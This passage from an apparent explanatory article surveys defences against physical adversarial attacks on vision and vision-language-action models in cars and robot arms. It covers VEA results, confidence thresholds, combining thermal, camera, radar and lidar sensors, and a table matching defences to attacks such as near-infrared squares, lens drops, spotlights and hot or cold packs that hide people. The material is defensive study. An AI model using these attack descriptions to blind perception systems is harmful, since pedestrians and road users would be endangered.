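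The researchers also used three other sets of questions. Across all combinations of model and question set, VEA raised accuracy under glare in ten cases, lowered it in eight and made no difference in two. With lens marks, it raised accuracy in 15 cases, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. Some of the largest changes come from a set of 50 questions, where a single answer changes accuracy by two percentage points. Alpamayo lost accuracy on questions about distances and directions in moving scenes, which Mammen and colleagues attribute to VEA adding no information about motion.

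A car could also ignore the model's low-confidence answers, but this works only if confidence falls when the picture gets worse. Under glare, Qwen was right 29.5% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 63.4 points. If it was consistently overconfident, its average confidence was about 93%, and a simple confidence threshold would have let most of its mistakes through.

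### Adding other sensors

A second sensor helps most if the attack doesn't affect it. Packs under a coat change a person's heat pattern but not their appearance to an ordinary camera. Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser pulses, would still detect the person. The benefit depends on how the system combines the sensors' results.

Suppose a thermal detector misses 80% of people in an aerogel coat, an ordinary camera misses 10% of them, and the errors are independent. If the system reacts when either sensor finds a person, it misses

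$$0.8 \times 0.1 = 8\%$$

of them. If it reacts only when both agree, it misses

$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 82\%$$

which is slightly worse than the thermal camera alone. Reacting to either sensor costs more false alarms. If each sensor reports a person who isn't there in 1% of pictures, the combined system does so in about 2%.

The ordinary camera is also least useful at night, when people rely most on the thermal one. If the ordinary camera missed 70% of people at night, the system that reacts to either sensor would miss 56%. An attacker may also be able to mislead both cameras at once. Hu and colleagues mention a printed patch, CDUPatch, that targets detectors combining visible and infrared images. Radar or lidar would be a more independent check because neither depends on the colour or warmth of clothing.

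Lidar with a fine enough resolution could confirm that an octagonal plate stands beside the road. This might expose an attack that hides a stop sign, but probably not one that changes a speed limit.

### Which defence addresses which attack

In this table, "proposed" means that the case for a defence rests on how the attack works and not on a measured result.

| Defence | Disturbance | Status | Result or expected effect | Cost or limit |
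|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting shapes | Near-infrared squares | Tested on photographs | 2.05% of attacks get through with a still camera, 25.3% from a moving car | Rejects 3.4% of clean pictures from a moving car |
| Retraining on artificial drops | Water on glass | Tested with real water | ASR falls by 22 to 27 points | 2.8 points of clean accuracy on everyday objects |
| Training on random colours | Spotlight on a robot arm | Tested on a real arm | SmolVLA's single-ball success rises from 0% to 67.5% | Robot stops telling colours apart |
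| ChromaGuard | Spotlight on a robot arm | Tested on a real arm | SmolVLA's red-or-blue success rises from 21.3% to 88.8% | $\pi_{0.5}$ still guesses the colour |
| Retraining on thermal patches | Hot and cold packs | Tested in software | ASR falls to 14.9% (AdvIB) or 28.16% (UPPA) | UPPA recovers to 36.89% after a new search |
| Inpainting | Cold packs | Tested in software | ASR falls from 86.21% to 66.09% | Can damage the person's heat pattern |
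| Smoothing | Near-infrared squares | Tested in software | ASR falls from 95.16% to 61.77% at best | 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy |
| VEA | Ordinary glare and lens marks | Tested in software | Helps some models and harms others | Not tested against an attacker |
| Infrared-cut filter | Near-infrared lamps and lasers | Proposed | Removes the pattern | Poorer vision at night |
| Global shutter | Stripes from flickering light | Proposed | No stripes form | More expensive sensor |
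| Lens cleaning and blockage detection | Drops and stickers | Proposed | Removes water or warns of a mark | May miss faint marks |
| Rain removal | Drops on the lens | Proposed | Fills in what the drops hide | May fill in the wrong content |
| Radar or lidar | Hot and cold packs | Proposed | Registers the body despite the packs | More false alarms if either sensor can trigger a reaction |
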